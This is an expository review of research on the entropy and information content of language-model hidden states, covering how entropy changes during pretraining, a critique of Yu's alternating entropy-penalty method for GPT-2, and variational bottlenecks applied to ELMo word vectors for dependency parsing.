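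An entropy estimate should be stable when the sample size changes. Matrix-based entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states, so its ceiling is 3.0 nats for a text of 20 tokens and 6.9 nats for one of 1,000. Comparing the two without accounting for this would make the longer text's states look more varied. Conklin and colleagues found that their estimates for single tokens, pairs and triples began to converge by about 5,000 text samples, while those for four-token sequences remained noisy because few such sequences recur. With joint binning, an estimate that rises by about 0.69 nats each time the sample doubles reflects only the number of samples.

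## How entropy changes when no penalty is applied

Ordinary training changes the entropy of a language model's hidden states a great deal, although the next-token loss has no term for it. In the open models that researchers have followed through training, entropy usually falls very early, when the model has learned almost nothing. It then rises for a long time, and often falls again as the model gets better at answering questions.

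Researchers can follow these changes when developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Most of the results below come from two model families with published checkpoints, Pythia and OLMo.

### The first fall

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints and had each model generate eight tokens per question. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the eight hidden states. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600, the next one. Many of the Pythia models' answers at this stage were a single repeated token, such as a line break.

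If all eight states had length 1 and every pair had exactly the average cosine, the matrix-based entropy would rise from 0.35 nats at step 150 to 1.66 nats at step 600, out of a maximum of 2.08. A penalty on this entropy would therefore favor the step-150 representation, even though the model can hardly do anything at that step.

The eight states all come from one answer, so the cosines don't show that different questions led to the same states. A model that keeps repeating a token will also naturally have similar states at each position. But the collapse is probably more than a side effect of repetition, because Gopalani and Hu could reduce it by intervening on attention. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighboring numbers in a sequence. Its loss stayed on a plateau while the average cosine rose to about 0.95, and both fell as the attention layer learned which numbers to attend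 to. When they multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten from the start of training, the cosine peaked at about 0.6 and the model learned the task sooner. Weakening that attention prolonged both the collapse and the plateau.

### The expansion and the second fall

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked entropy across different texts. They took the last layer's hidden state for the final token of each of 15,000 web texts, subtracted the average, and computed the effective number of directions, which is the exponential of the matrix-based entropy. This sample excludes the very long first-token states described in the previous section, so they can't account for the result.

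Li and colleagues found three phases in OLMo and Pythia models:

1. In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate is still increasing, the states collapse onto a few directions and the model's output is repetitive.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective number of directions grows two- to threefold.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it falls again as variance concentrates in the leading directions.

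The phase names describe only the curve, because the training objective stays the same throughout. The later phases can repeat, as they seem to in OLMo-2 7B.

During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those of a lookup model that predicts each token from the longest matching string in the training data. This resemblance peaked near the end of the expansion. It mostly reflects memorized short phrases, since the matching string was five tokens or shorter about 89% of the time on the trivia questions in this test. Accuracy on these questions rose mainly during the compression that followed, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

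Li and colleagues analyzed a small model in which entropy falls while the number of classes the model can tell apart increases. The model has a linear encoder, fewer dimensions than there are classes to predict, and some classes that are much more common than others. Trained with cross-entropy loss, it separates the common classes first and the rare ones later. By then it has no spare dimensions, so it separates the rare classes by reusing directions that already have high variance. Those directions grow faster than the rest, which makes the variance less even and lowers the entropy. This suggests an explanation for the fall in entropy other than the model first memorizing details and then merging them into concepts.

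For example, suppose the variance along one direction grows from 1 to 8 and along another from 1 to 2. The states are more spread out in both directions, but the split of the variance has changed from 50/50 to 80/20, so the effective number of directions falls from 2 to 1.65. When Li and colleagues made all classes equally common or provided enough dimensions, the compression phase disappeared. The small model is much simpler than a transformer, but it shows that matrix-based entropy can fall without the model merging anything.

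The low-variance directions also matter in the real models. Keeping only the 10 highest-variance directions of the hidden states reduced OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on the science questions from 97% to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Removing only those 10 left accuracy at 97%. Matrix-based entropy gives little weight to the low-variance directions, so a penalty could easily eliminate them.

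### Compression of information about the context

Conklin and colleagues measured mutual information instead, using the soft entropy estimator. They ran 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, through checkpoints of OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, with up to 512 tokens of context. Since most long contexts occur only once, they labeled each context by just its last one, two, three or four tokens, including the current one. For the target, they used the same number of following tokens. They call the information about the preceding tokens "complexity" and the information about the following tokens "expressivity", and average both over all layers.

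In OLMo2 7B, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Complexity then started to fall slowly at about the time the prediction loss began to level off. With single-token labels, expressivity stayed roughly constant as complexity fell, so the representation lost information about the current token but not about the next one. With three- and four-token labels, both fell. The pattern was similar on two other datasets.

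Complexity can fall without a fall in marginal entropy. Suppose a model sees two words, each in two contexts, with all four combinations equally likely, and has room for only two codes. If the code first represents the word and later represents the context, the information about the word falls from 1 bit to 0, but H(Z) stays at 1 bit. Something like this may be part of what happens in language models. Among fully trained models, those with a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about the two to four tokens of context did better on benchmarks.

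Conklin and colleagues describe the trained models as close to optimal compression, meaning that the ratio of expressivity to complexity is close to 1. They couldn't compute the information bottleneck's limit for large vocabularies, so they assumed it was the line where the two quantities are equal. Expressivity can't exceed complexity if complexity counts the entire context, but it can with shortened labels, because a hidden state can carry information from an earlier word that the label leaves out and use it to predict the next word. Some of the four-token estimates do cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

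The 32-billion-parameter model also compressed. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the expansion but then oscillated and slowly moved away from the line. Size may not fully explain the difference, since Pythia 1.4B compressed while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data, and that Pythia 6.9B was undertrained.

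Li and colleagues, however, found all three phases in Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and in models with fewer than 1 billion. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns how evenly variance is distributed in the last layer and the other information about nearby tokens in all layers. Whether a model like Pythia 6.9B "compresses" therefore depends on which property is meant.

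### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives the rank correlations between the single-token measures and the combined score.

| Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
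| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |

Models that keep less information about the current token tend to score higher, and the ratio is a better predictor than complexity alone. But a correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained, and the ratio didn't predict instruction following (0.07).

Conklin and colleagues took pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which raters preferred, and measured how much information the hidden states contain about whether a reply was the preferred one. Models with more of this information scored higher, and the correlation of 0.76 is the strongest in the paper. A model has to keep the distinction between preferred and other replies to do well on this measure, so the result isn't evidence for lowering entropy. The preferred replies were also often more correct or relevant, which may explain part of the correlation.

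### What later training stages do

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and give better answers. Li and colleagues tracked the effective number of directions during this further training in Tülu 3.1, an open chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The number rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies. It rose again during direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

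After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The fall in entropy thus accompanied more reliable answers but less variety in the solutions the model could find.

Li and colleagues also associate the rise in entropy during fine-tuning with poorer performance on unfamiliar data, but the evidence for this is weaker. They fine-tuned OLMo2 1B from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. Later checkpoints had a higher effective number of directions, and after fine-tuning on one dataset, their win rate against a model fine-tuned on another fell from 14% to 9%. The amount of pretraining changed along with the entropy, so either could explain the drop. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

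### Model categories and human categories

None of these measurements tests whether the representation contains concepts that a person would recognize. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing the word vectors inside more than 40 models with data from psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

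To test whether the models' categories match human ones, they grouped the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical groups). The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times larger. Older methods that give each word one fixed vector did about as well as recent language models, so broad categories don't seem to require much beyond statistics of which words occur together.

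The models matched people's ratings of typicality much less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird". For most models that predict the next token, the rank correlation between this closeness and the human ratings was below 0.15, compared with 0.38 for BERT. The layers whose clusters best matched human categories generally matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. That fits the worry that a representation with clean categories can lack finer distinctions. But a model could represent typicality in ways other than closeness to the category name, so a low correlation doesn't show that the information is missing.

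Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping C of the words X by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from each word's vector to the center of its group)

with β = 1, and a lower score counts as more efficient. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But k-means chooses clusters precisely to make the second term small. People's ratings don't supply vectors, so as the formula is written, the human categories also have to be scored with vectors that people never used.

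Suppose a model places four words at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups the first two together and the last two together, for a score of 1.25. Suppose people instead pair 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, because of a property the model doesn't represent. Their grouping scores 26. Both groupings carry 1 bit of information about the words, so the higher score shows only that people's categories don't match the model's geometry. It doesn't measure how efficiently people store those categories.

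*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) uses another method and gives some support to the claim that models have tidier concepts than people. It compares how models and people appraise emotions, and finds that the models' emotion concepts are more compressed, discrete and uniform. Emotions are much easier to tell apart from a model's appraisals than from a person's. This structure was already present before post-training in the one model family that the study traced through training. Such concepts would be easy to label, but the labels would fit the model better than they fit human emotions.

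### Why a penalty could have different effects

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 models that differ in data, size and training method, any of which could both raise benchmark scores and change the representation. They also computed correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but these don't account for differences in data and method. If better training data cause both higher scores and lower complexity, lowering complexity with a penalty wouldn't reproduce the benefit.

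A penalty also rewards ways of lowering entropy that ordinary training has no reason to use, such as lengthening one hidden state or staying close to the early collapse. The penalty's timing could matter too, because in the models that Li and colleagues studied, the useful compression came after a long expansion during which the models were already improving. A penalty applied at full strength from the first step would work against that expansion. Adding it later might avoid the problem, but we can't tell from observing ordinary training.

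The correlations make it plausible that a model can reduce some kinds of information in its hidden states without becoming less capable. Testing whether its concepts also become clearer would require training the same architecture on the same data with different penalty weights, then comparing the models at equal prediction loss. The comparison would have to measure both how well short descriptions fit the features and how many known concepts are still present.

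## A GPT-2 model trained to lower its matrix entropy

Few researchers have penalized the entropy of hidden states while pretraining a language model. The most direct attempt is a short workshop paper, *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (Yu, 2025). Yu trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch with a penalty on the matrix-based entropy of its hidden states. The penalized model had much lower entropy than an ordinary one and, surprisingly, also predicted web text better, even though the penalty competes with prediction. Yu did not test whether the hidden states became easier to interpret.

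### The objective, and collapse under a fixed weight

Yu's objective puts prediction first:

minimize H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) + … + H(Z_L), subject to the next-token loss being as low as possible

where Z_l stands for the hidden states of layer l and L is the number of layers. In the eight-word example, this objective selects the animal/tool code without anyone having to choose λ. The constant code fails the constraint, and any finer code has more entropy than it needs. The objective would also keep a concept that comes up in one token out of 10,000, because losing it raises the loss, however slightly.

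Gradient training can't easily enforce a constraint like this. The usual substitute is to add λ times the matrix-based entropy to the next-token loss. Yu tried this and found that it often led to collapse, with entropy falling to nearly zero while prediction got worse. Lengthening a single hidden state could have lowered the entropy that far without hurting prediction, so the worse predictions suggest that the model lost distinctions it needed. But Yu gives no figures for these runs, so we don't know which values of λ failed, how often, or by how much the loss rose. A smaller constant λ may have been safe.

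### Alternating between prediction and compression

Yu got the idea for the remedy from an ordinary training run. At each step, Yu computed the gradients of the next-token loss and the matrix-based entropy, and took the cosine between them. A step that improves prediction also lowers entropy when the cosine is positive, and raises it when the cosine is negative. The cosine changed sign repeatedly but irregularly, and did so more strongly and more often for the attention parameters than for the feed-forward ones. Yu calls this a memorization–compression cycle and compares it to the alternation between waking and sleep in animals.

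This is weak evidence for a cycle, because chance alone would also produce irregular sign changes. The cosine between two unrelated gradients with a million entries each is typically about 0.001 in magnitude, and its sign changes at random from step to step. Yu doesn't compare the measured sign changes with chance. A training method can still work even if the observation that inspired it was noise.

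The method, called Gated Phase Transition, switches between two phases:

1. In the prediction phase, the model trains on the next-token loss alone. The algorithm records the lowest loss so far and counts consecutive steps that fail to beat it by more than a threshold δ.
2. When the count reaches a set number, the "patience", the compression phase begins. The algorithm erases its recorded minimum for the loss and starts recording a minimum for the entropy of each penalized layer.
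3. In the compression phase, the model trains on the weighted sum of loss and entropy. If the loss rises above the lowest value of this phase by more than a fraction τ, the algorithm returns to the prediction phase at once.
4. Otherwise, it counts consecutive steps in which no penalized layer beats its own entropy minimum by more than δ. When this count reaches a second patience value, the prediction phase resumes.

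For example, with a patience of 3, δ = 0.01 and τ = 2%, the loss might fall from 3.40 to 3.35, and then to 3.345, 3.342 and 3.340. The last three steps each improve the minimum by less than 0.01, so compression starts. If the first loss in the new phase is 3.35, the limit is 3.35 × 1.02 = 3.417. Compression can continue at a loss of 3.38 or 3.40, but ends at 3.42.

Yu's text describes the algorithm as tracking a global minimum of the loss, but step 2 of the published pseudocode resets the minimum at the start of every compression phase. The tolerance is therefore relative to a recent loss, not the best loss the model ever reached. If a prediction phase ended before the model had recovered, the next compression phase would start from a worse loss and could add another τ to it. The loss did not keep rising this way in Yu's experiments, but the algorithm doesn't prevent it.

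The tolerance also removes the original objective's protection of rare concepts. Yu doesn't state the value of τ. If it were 1%, a loss of 3.3 nats could rise by 0.033 nats, or about 0.048 bits, before compression stopped. Losing the rare concept in the earlier example raises the loss by 0.0003 bits, so the model could lose about 160 such concepts without exceeding that limit. The next prediction phase might or might not restore them.

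The compression phase uses the same weighted sum that led to collapse, so any protection the method offers comes from ending that phase before the model collapses. Because the phases alternate, the penalty also applies during only part of training, which lowers its average weight. Yu doesn't compare the method with a smaller constant weight or with phases that switch on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the switching rule itself helps.

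### Results on web text

The main experiment used a 12-layer model and 0.73 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Yu trained one model on the next-token loss alone and another with the alternating method, penalizing layers 2 to 9. The loss on held-out text was 3.31 for the ordinary model and 3.15 for the penalized one, a reduction of 4.8%. The penalized model gave the token that came next about 17% more probability, measured by the geometric mean.

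The ordinary model was a fair baseline. Yu adapted the code of Modded-NanoGPT, a project whose contributors compete to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. The project description, reposted as Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, sets a target validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, so 3.31 is a reasonable result for a modified version, and 3.15 is remarkable.

The entropy of every penalized layer fell by more than half. The last two columns of this table show the smallest share of the trace that the largest eigenvalue could account for, calculated from Yu's entropy values.

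| Layer | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, penalized | Top direction's share, ordinary | Top direction's share, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.229 | at least 59% | at least 80% |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.222 | at least 60% | at least 80% |
| 4 | 0.609 | 0.147 | at least 54% | at least 86% |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.128 | at least 59% | at least 88% |
| 6 | 0.268 | 0.073 | at least 77% | at least 93% |
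| 7 | 0.311 | 0.034 | at least 73% | at least 97% |
| 8 | 0.247 | 0.048 | at least 78% | at least 95% |
| 9 | 0.127 | 0.054 | at least 88% | at least 95% |

The average reduction over these eight layers is 70.5%, the figure in the body of the paper. The abstract gives 50%, and Yu doesn't explain the difference. One guess is that 50% is the average over all 12 layers, which would require an average reduction of about 9% in the four layers without a penalty.

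### What the lower entropy consists of

The shares in the table are calculated from the entropy. Rényi entropy of any order is at least −ln p, where p is the largest eigenvalue's share, so an entropy of S means that p is at least e^−S. Yu doesn't say which order the experiments used, but this bound holds for all of them. The calculation assumes that Yu reports the entropy as the paper's formula defines it, without dividing by its maximum.

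On that reading, one direction already accounted for more than half of the total squared length in every penalized layer of the ordinary model. The penalty raised that share further, to at least 97% in layer 7. This concentration could come from a few very long hidden states, a large vector that the model adds to every state, or a real loss of variety among the states. Only the loss of variety would mean that the model uses fewer distinctions. GPT-style models normalize each token's hidden state before the next block uses it, so the model can make one state longer with little harm to its predictions.

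Yu doesn't report the lengths of the hidden states or an entropy recomputed after centering or rescaling them. These checks would also be useful because *Compression Hacking* (2025) finds that highly compressed language models tend to have strongly anisotropic representations, meaning that the hidden states are concentrated along a few directions. That study subtracts the mean first, so a shared vector doesn't fully explain the anisotropy in the models it covers. A dominant direction doesn't by itself make the rest of the representation easier to understand.

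The lower prediction loss is evidence against total collapse, but it is weaker evidence about the penalized layers than it would be in a standard GPT-2. Yu's model has extra connections that carry the output of early layers directly to late ones (layer 1 to layer 12, layer 2 to layer 11, and so on). At least one of these links two unpenalized layers, so information about the current text can bypass the compressed middle of the network. The middle layers presumably still do useful work, but a good final loss doesn't prove that they kept every distinction the model needs.

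### Multiplication

Yu also trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to multiply whole numbers, writing each digit as one token. The training set had 10 million equations with numbers of one to three digits. One test set had 10,000 equations of the same kind, and another had 10,000 with numbers of four to six digits.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, one to three digits | 0.010 | 0.011 |
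| Loss, four to six digits | 4.334 | 2.817 |
| Average matrix-based entropy, all 12 layers | 0.218 | 0.115 |

The loss on longer numbers fell by 35%, which Yu calls a substantial improvement in generalization. But a model that gave each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats per digit. If Yu's losses are in nats per token, as is usual, both models did worse than that because they were confident in wrong answers, the penalized model less so. Yu doesn't report how many answers were correct, but neither model is likely to have learned to multiply longer numbers.

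The stopping rule makes the comparison harder to interpret. The loss on longer numbers was unstable, so Yu stopped a run if this loss, measured on 1,000 separate equations, rose by more than 20% after step 800. The table of results labels the ordinary model 1085 and the penalized model 898, apparently the steps at which they stopped. If so, the ordinary model trained for almost 200 more steps, during which its loss on longer numbers could have kept rising. Yu leaves making the method more stable on such data to future work.

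Entropy also fell in some layers without a penalty, by 92% in layer 1 and 45% in layer 11. A penalty on some layers can therefore change the representation in others, so a test of interpretability should cover every layer.

### Two clusters

The third experiment trained a two-layer network on data that contained no language. Yu drew ten-dimensional inputs from two clusters, one with a mean of 1 in the first five coordinates and 0 in the rest, and the other with the reverse. To make the targets, Yu shifted the weights of a randomly initialized network in one direction for the first cluster and in the opposite direction for the second, so learning one task pulls the weights away from those the other task needs.

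A network that learned the tasks one after the other largely forgot the first, with an error of 0.43 on it, compared with 0.03 when training mixed both tasks. With mixed data, the alternating method had the same error of 0.03 on both tasks, but its hidden states formed clusters that were farther apart. The distance between clusters rose from 3.66 to 6.64, and the "separation ratio" rose from 4.11 to 8.08. Yu interprets this as the penalty disentangling conflicting memories, as sleep is thought to do.

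The paper doesn't define the separation ratio. If it is the distance between clusters divided by the spread within them, the implied spread fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. Almost all of the improvement would then come from the clusters moving apart rather than tightening.

Moving clusters apart also directly lowers matrix-based entropy. Suppose the hidden states have ten dimensions and form two clusters, with centers on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2. Within each cluster, the variance is 0.1 in every dimension. The direction through the centers then has 82% of the eigenvalue total and each of the other nine has 2%, which gives an entropy of 0.87 nats. Moving each center out to a distance of 4 raises the first share to about 95% and lowers the entropy to 0.32 nats, with no change in the scatter within the clusters. The penalty could therefore have produced the separation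 in Yu's network just by stretching the hidden states along one direction.

The separation also doesn't test interpretability. The two clusters were already distinct in the input, and a network could keep them far apart even if every unit responded to both. Yu knew which cluster was which, but interpreting a language model means finding out what its features represent without labels.

### The theory and the penalty concern different quantities

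Yu offers two theorems in support of the method. According to one, the objective is equivalent to the information bottleneck for language models. The proof relies on the network being deterministic, so that H(Z|X) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(Z). That step is correct for discrete entropy, but the experiments penalize matrix-based entropy, which the proof doesn't connect to H(Z).

The difference is especially large in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that these models map different prompts to different hidden states. If that holds throughout training, the H(Z) in Yu's theorem stays constant with or without a penalty. The matrix-based entropy in Yu's experiments, however, falls by 70%.

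The other theorem concerns the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. For N training examples, it bounds the gap by a constant times

2^(αH(Z)) × log N / √N

using the layer with the lowest entropy. This seems to say that lower entropy means better generalization. The proof starts from an earlier bound in which the number of distinct inputs, n, stands in place of 2^(αH(Z)). It then treats a hidden layer as the input and chooses α large enough that 2^(αH(Z)) is at least n. So α depends on the distribution and can rise as the entropy falls. With eight equally likely codes, H(Z) is 3 bits, α can be 1, and the factor is 8. If one code becomes so common that H(Z) falls to 1 bit while all eight remain in use, α has to be at least 3, and the factor is still at least 8. Only using fewer codes would lower it.

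Even then, the bound is too loose to be informative for web text. If nearly every one of the 0.73 billion training tokens has its own context, n is about as large as N, and the bound is about √N × ln N, or 550,000 nats, times an unknown constant. The model's loss is about 3 nats.

The experiments don't test the theorem either. The theorem covers new data from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply to multiplications longer than those in training. On multiplications of the trained length, where it does apply, the penalized model had a slightly higher loss. For web text, Yu reports the loss on held-out data but not on the training data, so the gap between the two is unknown. If the models saw each text only about once, the gap was probably small for both models, and the penalty must have helped the model learn faster rather than narrowed the gap.

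*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) provides some independent support for the general idea. It studies networks that memorize their training data and only much later start to generalize. In well-regularized networks, a measure of complexity rises during memorization and falls when the network finds a simpler pattern, while unregularized networks stay in the memorizing phase. The paper also introduces a spectral entropy penalty closely related to Yu's, but it doesn't test Yu's alternating method, so it isn't a replication.

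### How far to trust the numbers

Yu reports a single number for each condition, with no random seeds or estimate of variation. The paper leaves out the penalty weight, the order of the entropy, both thresholds and both patience values, and it doesn't link to code. Another researcher would have to guess these settings to repeat the experiment, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

It is also unclear whether the two web-text models used the same amount of computation. Yu says the setup was the same apart from the new method, which suggests equal data and steps, but doesn't give the number of steps or the training time for either model. A longer run or a better-suited learning rate could explain a gap of 0.16 nats, though luck with the random seed probably can't.

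The result is worth checking because doing so would take little compute. According to Trendshift, the Modded-NanoGPT project can now train its 124-million-parameter model in about 3 minutes on eight H100 chips. Computing the entropy would slow training, but dozens of runs would still be practical.

### How to test interpretability on these models

Yu's paper mentions interpretability only in its closing paragraph, which raises the safety concern that a system that generalizes well but isn't transparent may be riskier than one that mostly memorizes. No experiment in the paper examines what any unit or direction in the hidden states represents, though the same models would be enough to study this.

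A useful comparison would start with three kinds of training, each run with several seeds: next-token loss only, the alternating method, and a small constant penalty whose weight matches the alternating method's average. Because the penalized model reached a lower loss, any difference in interpretability between the final models might just reflect a better model. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints with equal loss, either by training the ordinary model until it reaches 3.15 or by using a checkpoint of the penalized model from when its loss was 3.31.

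Researchers should recompute the entropy with all hidden states centered and scaled to length 1 before looking for concepts. If the 70% reduction disappears, there is little reason to expect clearer concepts. Removing the connections between early and late layers would show whether the model still predicts well when it can't route information around the compressed layers.

The search for concepts should cover directions as well as single neurons, since a penalty on matrix-based entropy doesn't favor any particular axes. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that express hidden states as sums of a few features, could supply the directions, as long as every model's autoencoder has the same dictionary size and number of active features. The researchers would then score short descriptions of the features by detection, fuzzing and interventions.

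Since merging rare concepts can raise these scores, the researchers would also need to choose a list of known concepts before training, from common ones such as "animal" to ones that occur at most once in 10,000 tokens. They would then train a simple classifier on the hidden states to test whether each concept is still present, and measure the prediction loss on the relevant tokens to test whether the model still uses it. If the descriptions improved and the model kept every concept on the list, this would be the first direct evidence that Yu's penalty makes a language model more interpretable.

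## Variational bottlenecks on word and sentence representations

A variational bottleneck adds noise to a representation Z and penalizes an upper bound on I(X;Z), the information Z contains about the input X. The matrix-based entropy in Yu's experiments has not been proven to bound this information. Researchers have applied variational bottlenecks to language since 2015, and the early experiments produced the method's main success and its best-known failure.

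### The bound, with a small example

In a variational bottleneck, the encoder doesn't turn an input x directly into a code. It outputs a probability distribution p(z|x), usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each dimension, and the network draws the code z from that distribution. The mutual information is then

I(X;Z) = average over x of D[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and p(z) is the distribution of codes over all inputs. Computing p(z) would mean running the encoder on every possible input. The variational method replaces it with a simple reference distribution r(z), such as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

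average of D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + D[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

The last term is never negative, so the left side, known as the KL penalty, is at least as large as I(X;Z). Training minimizes

average of −log q(y|z) + β × D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

where q is a decoder that predicts the target Y from the code. A larger β means more compression.

For one Gaussian dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference above, the KL penalty is

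½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

Suppose the input is either "cat" or "saw", with equal probability, and the encoder gives them means of +1 and −1 and a σ of 0.5. The penalty for each word is then ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82 nats. The sign of z identifies the word about 98% of the time, and the true mutual information is 0.63 nats. The other 0.19 nats comes from the mismatch between p(z), which has two humps, and r(z), which has one.

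If the encoder reduces σ to 0.01, the KL penalty rises to 4.6 nats, although telling two words apart takes at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A high KL penalty is therefore weak evidence that a code contains much information, but a penalty of zero shows that it contains none, because every input then has the same distribution of codes.

### Compressing word vectors for a parser

Li and Eisner applied this method to word vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The experiment is now outdated as engineering, but it remains one of the clearest cases of an information penalty producing categories that people recognize.

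The task was dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word depends on and the relation between them. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" is the subject of "barked". The system worked in three steps:

1. ELMo, whose weights stayed fixed, produced a vector of 1,024 numbers for each word in its context.
2. A small network with one hidden layer turned each vector into a noisy code. In the continuous version, the code was a Gaussian vector with 5 to 512 dimensions. In the discrete version, it was one of 32, 64 or 128 tags, drawn at random from probabilities that the network computed.
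3. A parser read the sequence of codes and predicted the tree. It had no other access to the words.

Training minimized the parser's loss plus β times the KL penalty, for values of β from 10 down to 0.000001. The penalty applied to a code computed from ELMo's hidden states, and ELMo did not change. Li and Eisner trained separate systems for Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, on sentences of up to 30 words. The training data contained no part-of-speech labels such as "noun" or "verb".

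Li and Eisner were concerned that a word's code might describe its neighbors instead of the word itself, so they also penalized information that came from the context. The extra penalty turned out to matter little. Without it, the estimated contextual information was about 3.5 nats per word, compared with about 50 nats in total. Both figures are upper bounds, and the second must be loose, because 12.4 nats would be enough to give each of the English treebank's 254,000 tokens a unique code.

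As β fell, the codes kept more information about the words and the parser improved, but with diminishing returns. At the same KL value, 5-dimensional codes did about as well as 256-dimensional ones. The number of dimensions therefore seems to matter less than the noise, which can blur dimensions that the parser doesn't need.

### What survived the compression

At moderate compression (β = 0.001), a two-dimensional plot of the continuous codes showed clear clusters that matched the parts of speech, while the original ELMo vectors formed only vague clusters. At β = 1, the part-of-speech information was largely gone.

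For the discrete version, Li and Eisner trained a separate model to predict a word's part of speech from its tag. With 64 tags and β = 0.001, the tags contained on average 71% of the information in the part-of-speech labels. The share was about 80% for the best languages and below 60% for Chinese. In English, predictions were most accurate at β = 0.01. Stronger compression removed relevant information, and weaker compression led to overfitting.

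The codes also kept some distinctions that the part-of-speech labels don't make. At moderate compression, a classifier could tell transitive from intransitive English verbs with 87% accuracy, and the codes still encoded tense and number.

Word meaning mostly did not survive strong compression. Li and Eisner trained a classifier to recover each word's stem from its continuous code, such as "play" from "player". With light compression of the English vectors, its error rate could be below 15%. With stronger compression, at β = 0.01, it was 66% for ELMo's first layer and 89% for its second. In the other eight languages, the first-layer error rate rose from 20–39% at β = 0.0001 to 67–95% at β = 0.01.

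The best evidence that people can read the discrete tags comes from deterministic annealing, which starts with a large β and a single cluster containing every word. It then splits each cluster into two slightly different copies, lowers β, continues training, and merges any pair that hasn't diverged. Repeating these steps for English produced a hierarchy in which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs separated near the top. Further down, possessive pronouns ("his", "my"), reflexive pronouns ("herself") and question words ("why", "who") formed their own clusters. Li and Eisner judged these clusters by looking at them and didn't test descriptions of them on new text.

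The splitting was probably gradual because Li and Eisner's encoder compresses each word separately and can't copy a whole parse tree. The theorem of Kolchinsky and colleagues rules out useful intermediate levels of detail when the input almost determines the answer, as a sentence almost determines its parse, but it assumes that the encoder can use any code for the whole input, including a copy of the answer.

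### Why the task decided

For a Gaussian code, the KL penalty on a distinction depends on how far apart the encoder places the means and how little noise it adds, whether or not the distinction is syntactic. Only the parser's loss makes some distinctions more useful than others. Transitivity was useful enough to justify the penalty because verbs with and without objects belong in different trees, while the difference between "player" and "buyer" was not, because both words can take the same places in a tree.

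The clusters for common nouns and proper nouns overlapped after compression because both can be subjects or objects and take articles and adjectives. The difference between a name and an ordinary noun was of little use for parsing, although most readers would consider it a basic concept.

Li and Eisner expect that the same method, trained for sentiment analysis, would keep sentiment and discard most of the syntax. They didn't run this comparison, so the claim that the task determined what the code kept rests on the method's design and on which distinctions survived. Training two codes from the same vectors, each for a different task, would test this claim directly.

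The parsing scores in this table are the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right parent word and the right relation. The averages are calculated from the nine languages' scores.

| What the parser reads | English | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed ELMo vectors | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| 256 dimensions from principal component analysis | 82.3 | 79.1 |
| 256 dimensions from the same encoder, without noise | 83.9 | 81.6 |
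| 256 dimensions with noise and KL penalty | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Correct part-of-speech labels | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| 64 discrete tags with KL penalty | 74.2 | 70.3 |

The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of the noise and the penalty, which averages about one percentage point. The penalized continuous code had the best or joint best score in every language except Hindi, where it was not significantly worse than the best. The discrete tags scored higher than the correct part-of-speech labels in six languages.

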